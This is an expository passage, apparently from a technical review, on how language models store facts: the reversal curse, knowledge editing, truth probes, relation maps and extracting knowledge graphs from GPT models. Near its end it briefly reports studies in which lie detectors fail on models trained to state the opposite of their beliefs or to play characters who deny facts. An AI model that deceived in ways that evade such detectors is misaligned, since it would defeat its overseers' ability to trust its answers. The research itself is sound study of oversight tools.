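A newer remedy never shows the model the reversed fact. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) add sentences that link each name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". They prove that this is enough in a one-layer network, which stores what it knows in a single table of weights. Each weight is the support that one word in the question gives to one possible answer. The argument runs roughly as follows:

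1. The network adds the support from the person in the question to the support from the relation word, and the answer with the highest total wins.
2. The vector for "wife" is the exact opposite of the vector for "husband". If "husband" moves support from the wives to the husbands, "wife" moves it back.
3. Many tables would fit the training sentences. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends toward the one with the smallest nuclear norm. This is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is small when a few simple patterns account for the whole table.
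4. If the training text says only that Alice's husband is Bob, and likewise for other couples, the simplest table has Bob support every wife equally. The network can't pick out Alice.
5. The identity sentences require Alice to support Alice and Bob to support Bob. In the simplest table that also meets these requirements, Bob supports Alice more than any other wife.

A table for one couple gives an idea of why the last step works. Suppose training has set three of the four weights to 1 and left the support that Bob gives to Alice, x, free:

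| | Alice in the question | Bob in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Support for answering "Alice" | 1 | x |
| Support for answering "Bob" | 1 | 1 |

If x is 0, the nuclear norm is √5, or about 2.24. Its minimum is 2, which occurs when x is 1 and the two rows are identical. The simplest way to complete the table is therefore to fill in the reversed fact.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption about "husband" and "wife", which builds the inverse rule into the network. Ma and colleagues defend this assumption by citing word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The theorem also fixes how much attention the network gives to each word.

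Real models needed different training data. Ma and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on 100 randomly matched couples, and sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" had no effect on reversal. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from about zero to about 50% when the training data included sentences like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and six copies of each original fact. The new sentence doesn't mention Bob, but it describes the path from husband back to wife, so it comes closer to teaching the reversed fact than the theorem suggests.

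The result also depended heavily on the length of the names and on weight decay, a training setting that keeps the weights small. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers and about 10% when they were three tokens long. It ranged from 12% to 55% depending on weight decay. The model could also learn to copy the name in the question and answer that the wife of Bob is Bob. With the plain identity sentences, it did this about 60% of the time. Nobody can be their own wife, so in those cases the remedy replaced a gap in the model's knowledge with an error.

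### Models that fill in blanks

Masked diffusion models write text by starting with blanks and filling them in over several passes, in any order. In training, they learn to restore randomly hidden words from the text on both sides. If the sentence is "A is B", training will sometimes hide A, and the model will learn to recover it from B. Jeon and colleagues noticed that this does not fully explain why such models suffer less from the reversal curse, because the model was trained to fill in "___ is B", whereas the reversed question is "B is ___".

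Their explanation separates what the model stores from how it retrieves it. In a one-layer model, the support that B gives to A at a blank is:

support = α × Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) is a stored weight that doesn't depend on word position, and α is the blank's attention to B. Training on "___ is B" raises Y(A, B), which "B is ___" also uses. The higher weight helps with "B is ___" only if α doesn't drop sharply when the blank moves from before B to after it. Jeon and colleagues prove that, with a common way of encoding word positions, the scores that determine attention in the two arrangements are positively correlated on average. The correlation is at least 0.34 for distances of up to 50 tokens.

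The proof needs a statistical assumption about the network's internal vectors that Jeon and colleagues call an idealization. Two large diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, behave in ways that fit the theory, but they can still have reversal failures. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that reading in both directions doesn't eliminate them, and that a weight change fitted to one form of a question can still fail on the reversed form.

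### One stored fact or two

A model that answers correctly in both directions of a relation may have stored one fact that it uses for both, or a separate fact for each. If it stored two, changing one may leave the other as it was, which would make the model's answers inconsistent.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked for evidence of a single record in two models that had overcome the reversal curse. They studied BERT-large, which learns by filling in blanks, and Gemma 3 4B, an ordinary next-word model that they trained on sentences each preceded by a partly blanked copy. On facts about invented celebrities that the models had seen in only one order, BERT answered 86% of the reversed questions correctly and Gemma answered 45%, compared with near zero for Gemma after standard next-word training.

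When the training was repeated without ever hiding the name that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to 0% in both models. The models answered reversed questions only if their training had required them to predict that name; reading the sentence in both directions was evidently not enough.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the activations just before the models answered, and found that those for a fact and its reverse were far apart. This is weak evidence that the models store the two separately, because the two questions have different answers, so the activations would probably differ even if a model had stored a single fact. A second test is more informative. If a model had a general operation for reversing facts, the change in activations from a fact to its reverse should look different from the change to some other fact. A simple classifier could not tell these changes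 apart. In Gemma, a fact's reverse looked like an unrelated fact, and in BERT it looked like another fact about the same subject.

The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so it may have missed a more complicated link. Still, the simplest reading is that these models store two records, and Jeon and colleagues' formula supports this reading. In the formula, Y(A, B), which recovers A from B, and Y(B, A), which recovers B from A, are different weights. Masked training raises both because it hides each name in turn, but the formula doesn't link them. A bilinear structure would link them by using one matrix per relation to connect the two entities in both directions.

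### Changing one fact and testing the rest

Knowledge editing changes a particular fact in a trained model without retraining it. ROME, an early method, treats part of the network as a store of keys and values, and adjusts the weights so that the key for a subject retrieves a new object. Editing gives researchers another way to study implied facts, because they know which fact they changed and can check whether the facts it implies changed too.

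Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built the RippleEdits test for this purpose in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. One of their examples gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The test then checks six things:

| Test | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Nicholas also has Prince as a sibling |
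| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Nicholas's profession |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, include Nicholas |
| Subject aliasing | Prince has the new brother under his full name too |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person |

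Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and only questions the model could answer before the edit. Even so, three editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% on these questions across the models and sets of facts. With ROME on GPT-J, logical generalization was 54% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because an edit to a popular subject affects many more facts.

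Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than editing the weights. On a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it scored 29 points higher than ROME on average. As with reversal, the models drew conclusions more reliably from a fact in the prompt than from one in their weights.

Later methods make the edit itself almost perfectly, but the edited models still often miss the facts that follow from it. *SUIT* (2025) tested three methods on 100 single edits to popular subjects. All three scored between 19% and 26% on logical generalization, and zero on questions that refer to the edited subject through another entity, like the one about the founder of Paisley Park Records.

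Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. On Llama 3 8B, existing methods scored 54% to 63% on logical generalization, and theirs scored 72%. However, they gave every method a set of related facts to change or preserve along with each edit, so part of the improvement over single edits probably comes from teaching the model the consequences directly.

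Their results also show that five existing editing methods, applied to GPT-J, updated an average of 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed but corrupted 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same. Huang and colleagues' method tries to balance updating the first group against preserving the second, and it rejects edits that appear too risky.

A test of whether a model learns the consequences of an edit depends on the rules used to derive them. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) extract these rules automatically from a knowledge graph. One example changes the citizenship of the actress Valerie Hobson and requires her husband's nationality to change too. Spouses often share a nationality, but they don't have to, so a model that leaves his unchanged isn't wrong. The paper reports a gap of up to 24% between scores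 on edited facts and on facts that supposedly follow from them. It tested only GPT-2 models, which scored at most 16% with ROME even on the edited facts.

Training on many documents can spread a change more widely than a single edit. *Believe It or Not* (2025) compared prompting and AlphaEdit, a more recent editing method, with training on invented articles, textbooks and other documents that all treat a false fact as true. Training on these documents was the most effective at making the false fact affect related answers, including estimates several steps removed from it. This method again relies on supplying more of the surrounding knowledge.

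### Why small updates struggle with "not" and "and"

Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026) offer a mathematical reason why consequences don't follow automatically. Their paper, *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, examines the assumption that a small change to a network's weights will carry over to logically related statements. For a small change Δθ, the score the model gives to a statement p changes by approximately:

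change in score of p ≈ φ(p) · Δθ

Here φ(p) is the gradient, a list of how strongly the score responds to each weight. An update that raises the score of "Paris is the capital of France" should lower the score of "Paris is not the capital of France" by the same amount. This holds for every update only if the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −1.

In Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models, the similarity was about +0.85. An update that makes a fact more likely will therefore often make its denial more likely too, perhaps because the two sentences share nearly all their words. *Negation Neglect* describes a related problem in ordinary training, where documents that deny a claim can lead a model to accept it.

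The +0.85 is a fact about particular models, which better training might change. Chang and colleagues also prove that a more ambitious goal is out of reach for any model. They add the word "and", which a chain of facts needs. Durand's country of birth, for example, follows from the combined statement that Durand was born in Lyon and Lyon is in France. The proof is short:

1. Assume that the gradient of "p and q" depends only on the gradients of p and q, through some function F. Assume also that if a weighted sum of gradients is zero, it remains zero after each statement in it is joined to q. It follows that F is bilinear, so multiplying either input by a number multiplies the output by that number.
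2. Write u for the gradient of p. "p and p" means the same as p, so F(u, u) = u.
3. The gradient of "not p" is −u, and "not p and not p" means the same as "not p", so F(−u, −u) = −u.
4. Because F is bilinear, the two minus signs cancel, and F(−u, −u) = F(u, u) = u.
5. Therefore u = −u, which is possible only if u is zero. A small update could then have no effect on p at all.

The theorem requires the logic to hold for every possible small update, so an editor could still find a particular update that respects both "not" and "and". The theorem may not cover long training in which the gradients change substantially, and it doesn't limit what a model can work out from facts in its prompt. Chang and colleagues state these limits and also prove that "not" and inverse relations are compatible if the network has a suitable structure, so the theorem doesn't make the reversal curse inevitable.

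The first assumption is also open to doubt. Suppose a model learns that Durand was born in Lyon. It should become much more confident that "Durand was born in Lyon and Lyon is in France", but hardly any more confident that "Durand was born in Lyon and Lyon is in Spain". The right change in confidence depends on whether the model already believes the second half, and the gradients of the two halves may not contain that information. A sensible way of updating beliefs could therefore violate the assumption. The theorem rules out one strong guarantee, but the evidence against real editing methods comes from their test results.

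### What this does to an extracted graph

A failed reversal usually leaves a link missing from a graph built from the model's answers. For example, a model may name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but answer "unknown" when asked for her child. Many spouse links are missing in this way from GPTKB, a large graph extracted from a GPT model. A program can add such links by applying the inverse rule.

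A model that hasn't learned an implied fact may contradict itself if it is forced to guess. Uriah Hawthorne, one of the people Berglund and colleagues invented, is the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". If a model correctly describes Hawthorne as the composer but names somebody else when asked who composed the work, its answers conflict, because the work has only one composer.

A partial edit can create a contradiction. Suppose a model gives Lyon as Durand's city of birth and France as the country, and someone edits the city to Brussels. If the model still gives France as the country of birth and correctly places Brussels in Belgium, its answers can't all be true.

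Cohen and colleagues' error analysis suggests how often this might happen. They examined 200 questions that LLaMA got wrong after a ROME edit. In 45% the model gave no real answer, which leaves a gap. In 20.5% it gave the old answer, and in 34.5% it named something else or produced irrelevant text. An old or otherwise wrong answer contradicts the edit when the rules allow only one answer. When the researchers put the new fact in the prompt instead, LLaMA gave no real answer in 71% of its failures and the old answer in 11%.

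## Evidence from inside the network

A network that gives contradictory answers may still store a consistent set of facts and distort some of them when putting them into words. Ahmad and colleagues found something like this in Llama-3B. The model's verdicts barely separated true Arabic claims from false ones, although a truth probe separated them well. If that were typical, reading a knowledge graph from the activations might give a more consistent result than asking the model questions.

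### How a truth probe works

A truth probe has access to a language model's activations but not to the text. Researchers build one in four steps:

1. Collect statements whose truth they already know, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false).
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at its last word in one layer. In most current models a word's activations depend only on that word and the ones before it, so only the end of the statement can reflect the whole.
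3. Fit weights w and a constant b so that p = σ(w·h + b) is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Here h is the list of activations, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
4. Test the probe on topics that were absent from the training statements.

The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations, hence the term "truth directions". Some probes use a small neural network instead.

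Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an earlier probe of this kind for LLaMA-30B. It was right 69% to 97% of the time on topics left out of its training. A probe can do this only by using something the model has learned. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B using statements about animals. The probes scored 1.0 with the model's trained weights and 0.50 to 0.58 with random weights, where guessing scores 0.5.

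Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did poorly on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", correctly classifying only 37% to 41% of negated scientific facts. A probe that does worse than chance on these sentences tends to give a statement and its negation the same label, which is a contradiction. Accuracy rose to only 53% to 60% after the researchers added the original versions of the test facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that accompanies truth in simple sentences.

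### Contrast-consistent search

People can only label statements they are sure about, so a probe may learn to detect "true and widely believed" rather than just "true", because both fit the same labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels by using contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction that obeys a rule of logic.

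CCS answers each question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activations for each. It subtracts the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" case and the average "No" activations from every "No" case, so that the probe can't simply tell the two words apart. It then fits a probe that makes this quantity as small as possible:

loss = [p(yes) + p(no) − 1]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

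The first term requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to sum to one. Answering 0.5 to everything would satisfy that, so the second term penalizes uncertain answers. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is right. It also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever labeling was more accurate.

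Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after correcting for their bias toward one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The accuracy of CCS also varied with the wording of the prompt about half as much as that of the models' own answers. When the prompt began with a series of wrong answers, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed at about 83%. This looked like evidence that models have stable knowledge even when their answers vary, although most of the datasets tested things like the sentiment of a review or the ending of a story, not recall of facts.

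The rule turned out to be too easy to satisfy. A probe can satisfy it by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. If the probe outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't, the two numbers always sum to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved this for every such property in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They acknowledge that the proof doesn't show that training would find these probes, but their experiments show that it can find them. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie-review prompts for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In many runs, CCS sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word, and its accuracy on sentiment was no better than chance. When the prompt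 reported the opinion of an invented expert called Alice, CCS learned to predict her opinion.

Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar problem with plain facts. Their CCS probes satisfied the rule almost perfectly but were right only 50% to 57% of the time, usually because they had learned to detect "not" despite the subtraction step.

Adding more rules would exclude some of these false candidates, but it wouldn't single out the truth, because the opinions of a consistent but mistaken person would also obey every law of logic, including the rules for inverse and single-valued relations. Farquhar and colleagues expected models' simulations of other people to cause this kind of confusion. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examined a related problem by testing eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who deny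 established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, particularly when the right and wrong answers came from the same character. Consistency is a poor criterion for finding a probe, although it is reasonable to check a probe's verdicts for it.

### One direction for a statement and its negation

Bao and colleagues replied that the failures on negated statements came from the models, not the probes. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. In Llama-2-7B, the probes did not beat chance on any topic. They beat chance on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. In the stronger models, four kinds of probe gave nearly the same results. However, any score above 0.5 counted as a success, which is a low threshold.

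Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined every layer instead of one per model. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" classified such sentences almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. But in layers 4 to 10 it misclassified nearly every negated sentence, rating false ones above true ones. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. The early layers may represent only whether the city and the country belong together. Paris and Australia don't, so a probe that relies on this feature would classify the true sentence "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false.

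Bao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B at about layer 12. Poulis and colleagues found that the network is in transition there, with two directions about equally strong, one that reverses under "not" and one that doesn't. Some of the difference Bao and colleagues saw between models may therefore come from the choice of layer. Better models may still agree more across negation, but testing one layer per model can't establish that.

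A third experiment, reported in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), used new probes trained on the negated statements themselves. In Llama 3.1 8B, these separated true from false statements as well as probes trained on the originals did. This suggests that even where a probe fails to transfer from the originals to the negations, the network can encode the truth of both, but in different ways.

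### Facts that have to be combined

Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that take different amounts of work to evaluate. Their probes detected the truth of simple facts in early to middle layers and the truth of arithmetic statements in later layers. At layer 25, a probe trained on single facts also worked on negated facts and on two facts joined by "and".

The probe failed on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Training on a similar task didn't help much. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. All these tasks use the same kind of knowledge about cities, so a lack of knowledge probably didn't cause the failure. In arithmetic, a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

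Chains of relations also involve an intermediate result. To judge which country Durand was born in, a model may first have to recall the city and then its country. Poulis and colleagues didn't test such chains, and their models had at most 9 billion parameters. But the pattern suggests that a probe could read single triples reliably and still misjudge statements that follow from several of them.

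A probe's output also depends on the prompt. Placing "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the truth direction nearly perpendicular to the original in many layers. A probe fitted to plain statements may therefore misclassify the same statements when they follow a question.

### Rewording as seen from inside

If a network's facts were stable and only its answers varied, rewording a statement should not weaken the network's internal signal of whether the statement is true. Haller and colleagues tested this by adding typos and stray punctuation, changing the word order ("Much to learn, you still have") and translating statements into French and Spanish. They trained and tested new probes on each altered version, so a drop in the probes' performance would mean that the signal itself had weakened.

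In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes scored at least 0.96 on simple original statements. The scores fell as typos, punctuation and odd word order made the text less predictable to the model. Translation lowered them more, even though it didn't make the text less predictable. The decline was about as steep for questions the model answered correctly as for the full set. This is probably the best evidence against the view that the model's knowledge is fully stable and only its answers vary.

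It has two weaknesses. The alterations are artificial, and some may make a sentence hard for anyone to understand. Machine translation also makes mistakes, so some translated statements may no longer mean the same thing. ParaRel gives a further reason for caution, because it found that activations can group by wording even though this grouping doesn't explain inconsistent answers. Haller and colleagues' results also don't support the idea that larger models have sturdier knowledge. In one comparison of model families, the signal weakened fastest in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, and hardly at all in Gemma 3 4B.

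### Relations as linear maps

Truth probes judge complete statements. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how a network gets from a subject to an object. They tried to replace most of that calculation with one simple formula per relation:

o ≈ W s + b

Here s stands for the activations at the end of the subject's name in a middle layer, and o for the final activations from which the network predicts the answer. The matrix W and the vector b are fixed for the relation. To estimate them, the team took eight examples of the relation, calculated how small changes in s would alter o, and averaged the results. They then scaled W up, because this method underestimates how much o changes.

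The tests covered 47 relations and used only facts the model could already recall. For 48% of the relations, the formula gave the same answer as the full network for most subjects. The formula did poorly on "company CEO", even though the model named these CEOs correctly. Networks evidently retrieve some facts in a more complicated way.

The team also tested whether the network uses what the formula describes. GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". They used the formula to calculate how to change the activations for Miles Davis so that the answer should become "guitar", then made the change and checked the model's prediction. Such edits could control the output, which is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy.

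Later work suggests that the maps are less specific than they seemed. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of other relations and found that the maps extract broad properties such as "country of X", which covers both the country of a capital city and the country of a dish.

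Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the original test on OLMo-3-7B. The formula matched the model 87.5% of the time for a country's capital and 7.5% of the time for a person's father. They could largely predict such differences without using the relation, by measuring how highly the model ranked its own answer about the capital or the father, correct or not, among possible continuations of "France is known for" or "Tom Cruise is known for". The formula tended to work better for relations where the answer ranked higher, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations.

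A linear map of this kind works in one direction, from the activations for "France" to the prediction "Paris". It doesn't determine what the network will do when the question starts with Paris. Two linear maps, one for each direction, could give contradictory answers.

### Relations as matrices that work both ways

A bilinear structure ties the two directions together. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, looked for one in which each relation r has a matrix M, and the score of a triple is:

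score(s, r, o) = sᵀ M o

The vectors s and o represent the subject and the object, and the score sᵀ M o should be 1 for true triples and 0 for false ones. Swapping the rows and columns of M gives its transpose, Mᵀ. Since sᵀ M o equals oᵀ Mᵀ s, the transpose gives the reversed triple the same score, so if M represents "husband", Mᵀ represents "wife".

Suppose Cara's mother is Ann and Ann's husband is Ben. Represent the three people by the vectors (1, 0, 0) for Ann, (0, 1, 0) for Ben and (0, 0, 1) for Cara. Each matrix then has three rows for subjects and three columns for objects, with a 1 for each true triple and 0 elsewhere:

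| Matrix | Position of its only 1 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| M(mother) | Cara's row, Ann's column | Cara's mother is Ann |
| M(husband) | Ann's row, Ben's column | Ann's husband is Ben |
| M(husband)ᵀ | Ben's row, Ann's column | Ben's wife is Ann |
| M(mother) × M(husband) | Cara's row, Ben's column | Cara's father is Ben |

The product works because the mother matrix leads from Cara to Ann and the husband matrix then leads from Ann to Ben. (Kim and colleagues write the two factors in the opposite order, but with this score the mother matrix has to come first.) If Dan replaces Ben in the husband matrix, the transpose gives Ann as Dan's wife and the product gives Dan as Cara's father, with no further change. The result for Cara's father is right only if a mother's husband is always the father of her children, as in Kim and colleagues' data.

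The structure doesn't prevent every contradiction. Ann's row could contain two 1s, which would give her two husbands, so the structure alone doesn't enforce the single-valued rule.

With three people, the matrices are just tables of facts. A real network is a harder test, because one matrix per relation has to work for people who weren't used to fit it. Kim and colleagues trained 27 models of 206 million parameters from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten. The training text gave all the relations for half the families and left out every "father" and "mother" relation for the rest. The models could work out the missing facts from the others, for example by inferring who Tom's father is from a statement that a man's son is Tom.

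All the models learned the training facts perfectly, but their results on the missing facts differed, partly because of weight decay, the setting that keeps weights small. Models with little weight decay failed on the missing facts, while those with more either became almost perfect or still failed, depending on the random starting point.

The researchers then compared a successful model with a failed one, fitting the matrices on 125 families and testing them on 125 others. In the middle layers of the successful model, the matrices identified the right person more than 95% of the time, compared with about a third by chance. Transposes and products also worked well there. The failed model showed little structure on any of these tests. Linear maps performed at about chance level even in the successful model, which fits Rohweder and colleagues' poor result for fathers.

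The linear and bilinear methods are more similar than their names suggest. For a given subject, the bilinear score also applies a linear map, then compares the result with each candidate's vector. But it compares vectors from the same layer, so the same matrix can be used in both directions. The bilinear matrices were also trained on far more examples than the linear maps. The extra examples can't explain the contrast between the two models, since the same bilinear method found little in the model that failed.

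The most relevant result for consistency came from edits in which the team changed one woman's husband at a time and checked whether the new man's wife and children changed too. Both models learned the new husband, but only the successful one usually updated the related facts. Across models, the accuracy of the bilinear matrices accounted for 94% of the variation in how well edits spread. This is a correlation, and the team didn't remove or alter the bilinear structure to see whether edits would then fail. They suggest that certain attention heads, the parts of the network that compare words, may implement this structure.

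The families may also have been unusually easy to reverse, because every question contained the family's surname and the model only had to choose among ten first names. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, models had great trouble when the names changed places. Kim and colleagues say that nobody knows whether large pretrained models contain the same structure. Coda-Forno and colleagues' results suggest that Gemma 3 4B does not, since a fact and its reverse looked like two unrelated records in that model.

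### Decodable information and information in use

An accurate probe shows that someone can extract information from the activations, but the network may not use that information when it answers. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. A nephew who reverses every tip will make excellent forecasts, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or act on them.

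Changing a model's activations can show whether they affect its answers. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama-3.3-70B. They found a general truth direction that worked for definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics, as well as directions that each worked for only one of these. Pushing the activations along a specific direction made the model more confident in correct answers relative to wrong ones, while pushing along the general direction slightly reduced that relative confidence. The general direction may therefore play no part in producing the answers, even though it is the natural place to look for a single store of everything the model treats as true. Alternatively, the push may have been too crude to reveal its role.

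Networks may also contain information about contradictions that doesn't appear in their answers. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) gave 85 statements to Gemma 3 4B, some of them contradictions or paradoxes, such as an object that is entirely red and not red. A probe separated coherent statements from the rest with an accuracy of 0.79, averaged over the two groups, compared with 0.67 for the model's own labels. The sample is tiny, and Lee didn't test whether the model uses the information the probe detected.

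Probes of larger models haven't removed these doubts. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. When prompts led the models to lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models. But detectors that relied on activations did much worse on 13 models that Cooney trained to say the opposite of what they believed, as judged from their written reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about a model's beliefs.

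## Extracting a whole knowledge graph from a model

Researchers have extracted the largest knowledge graphs from language models by asking the models questions rather than by reading their activations. A program asks the model about one thing, picks out the names in the answer, and then asks about each of those, much as a web crawler follows links from page to page. Nobody has to decide in advance which facts to test, so a crawl can expose faults that benchmarks don't test for. However, the crawl also adds faults that are easy to mistake for the model's.

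### From LMCRAWL to GPTKB

Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, built an early crawler, LMCRAWL, for a version of GPT-3. It handles each entity as follows:

1. Ask the model for other names of the entity, such as "William Jefferson Clinton" for Bill Clinton.
2. Ask which relations apply to it, such as place of birth or employer.
3. Ask for other ways to describe each relation.
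4. Ask for the objects of each relation, after showing the model examples in which the reply is "Don't know".
5. Keep an object only if at least two wordings of the relation produce it.
6. Start again with the entities found in step 4.

To make the "Don't know" examples, the team took questions that GPT-3 had answered wrongly and replaced the wrong answers with "Don't know". Crawling two steps out from each of 100 test entities gave graphs in which 82% of triples were true, compared with 43% for a plain version without paraphrases or "Don't know". For 20 famous entities, 91% were true. The team stopped at two steps because of the cost, and because one mistake leads to further queries about the wrong things.

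These safeguards also affect which inconsistencies a graph can show. Step 5 removes many answers that depend on the wording, so they can't be counted in the graph, and "Don't know" leaves gaps where the model would likely have made errors. For later work, Cohen and colleagues suggested checking that links such as "father of" and "child of" agree.

GPTKB, a series of graphs from a group in Dresden, gives up most of these safeguards for scale. For the first version, described in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-4o-mini once per entity to list everything it knew about that entity as triples. They suggested 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects, 5 or 10 for obscure ones, and an empty list for any the model didn't know. The same model then identified which objects were named entities, and these were added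 to the queue of entities to ask about. The crawl started from Vannevar Bush, an American engineer, reached Alan Turing in two steps, and stopped after ten layers.

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, repeated the exercise with GPT-4.1, and a third version followed in 2026:

| Graph | Model | Triples | Entities | Cost | Time | Judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | $3,500 | 27 hours | 31% |
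| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | $14,136 | 18 days | 75.5% |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | $6,992 | 70 days | 92.8% |

In each case another language model judged a sample of 1,000 triples against web search results. The judge rated only 7% as false and 61% as plausible, so the 31% looks worse than it is.

### Merging the names

A crawl produces many names for the same relation, such as "instanceOf", "isA" and "InstanceOf". The first GPTKB had 788,000 relation names. To reduce them, Hu and colleagues go through the names from the most to the least common, and compare each one with all the more common names. They merge it into the most similar of these if the similarity exceeds a threshold:

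threshold = 1.4 × log(uses of this name) / log(uses of the commonest name), kept between 0.75 and 0.95

The most common relation had about 3.1 million uses, so a name with 10,000 uses needs a similarity of 0.86 to merge, while a name with 100 uses needs only 0.75. The threshold is lower for rare names because they are more likely to be odd variants. Merging reduced the number of relations to 567,000, and the same procedure cut the number of classes (types of thing, such as "film") from 103,000 to 4,715.

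The similarity score compares only the names. "Founder" and "founder of" look almost identical, although one is the inverse of the other.

Entities got less attention. In the first version, the program checked only people for duplicates, and it compared only those with the same date of birth. If the model gave one man two birth dates under two spellings of his name, the program never compared the two records, so he stayed in the graph as two people and the contradiction went undetected.

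### What the audit found

*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) examined GPTKB v1.5. About 75% of sampled triples were true, and accuracy held steady in the deeper layers, even though fewer of the entities there had a Wikidata entry. The team also collected 50 triples they couldn't verify, 32 of which had a real subject but the wrong object. For example, the graph has William McKinley representing Ohio's 7th congressional district instead of its 17th.

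A false triple doesn't by itself make a graph inconsistent. The audit's other findings bear on consistency more directly, but they are of different kinds:

| Fault | What the audit reports | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Missing reverse links | 16% of spouse links and 23% of sibling links exist in both directions | Mostly gaps |
| Aliases | 112,000 subjects have separate entries under other names | Artefact that can hide contradictions |
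| Type clashes | Over 4,000 family links join a fictional character to a real person | Artefact |
| Wrongly merged relations | "Founder" and "founder of" count as one relation | Artefact that can create contradictions |
| Mixed objects | "Children" takes both names and numbers | Contradiction only if the number is too small for the names |

Aliases make a graph look more consistent than the model is. The first GPTKB had five entries for the river Elbe, under names such as "River Elbe" and "The Elbe River". Three gave its length as 1,094 km and two as 1,091 km. These lengths contradict each other in the graph only if someone merges the entries into one river. Merging duplicates can therefore add contradictions to a graph, and here the contradiction would be real, since the model gave both lengths.

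We learn much less about the model from the type clashes. One comes from the play *Hamilton*, whose title character has a wife called Eliza Hamilton. The crawler queued only her name, and the model then described the historical woman, so the graph shows a fictional man married to a real person. GPT-4.1 may well distinguish the character from the woman, but the crawler discarded the context the model needed to do so.

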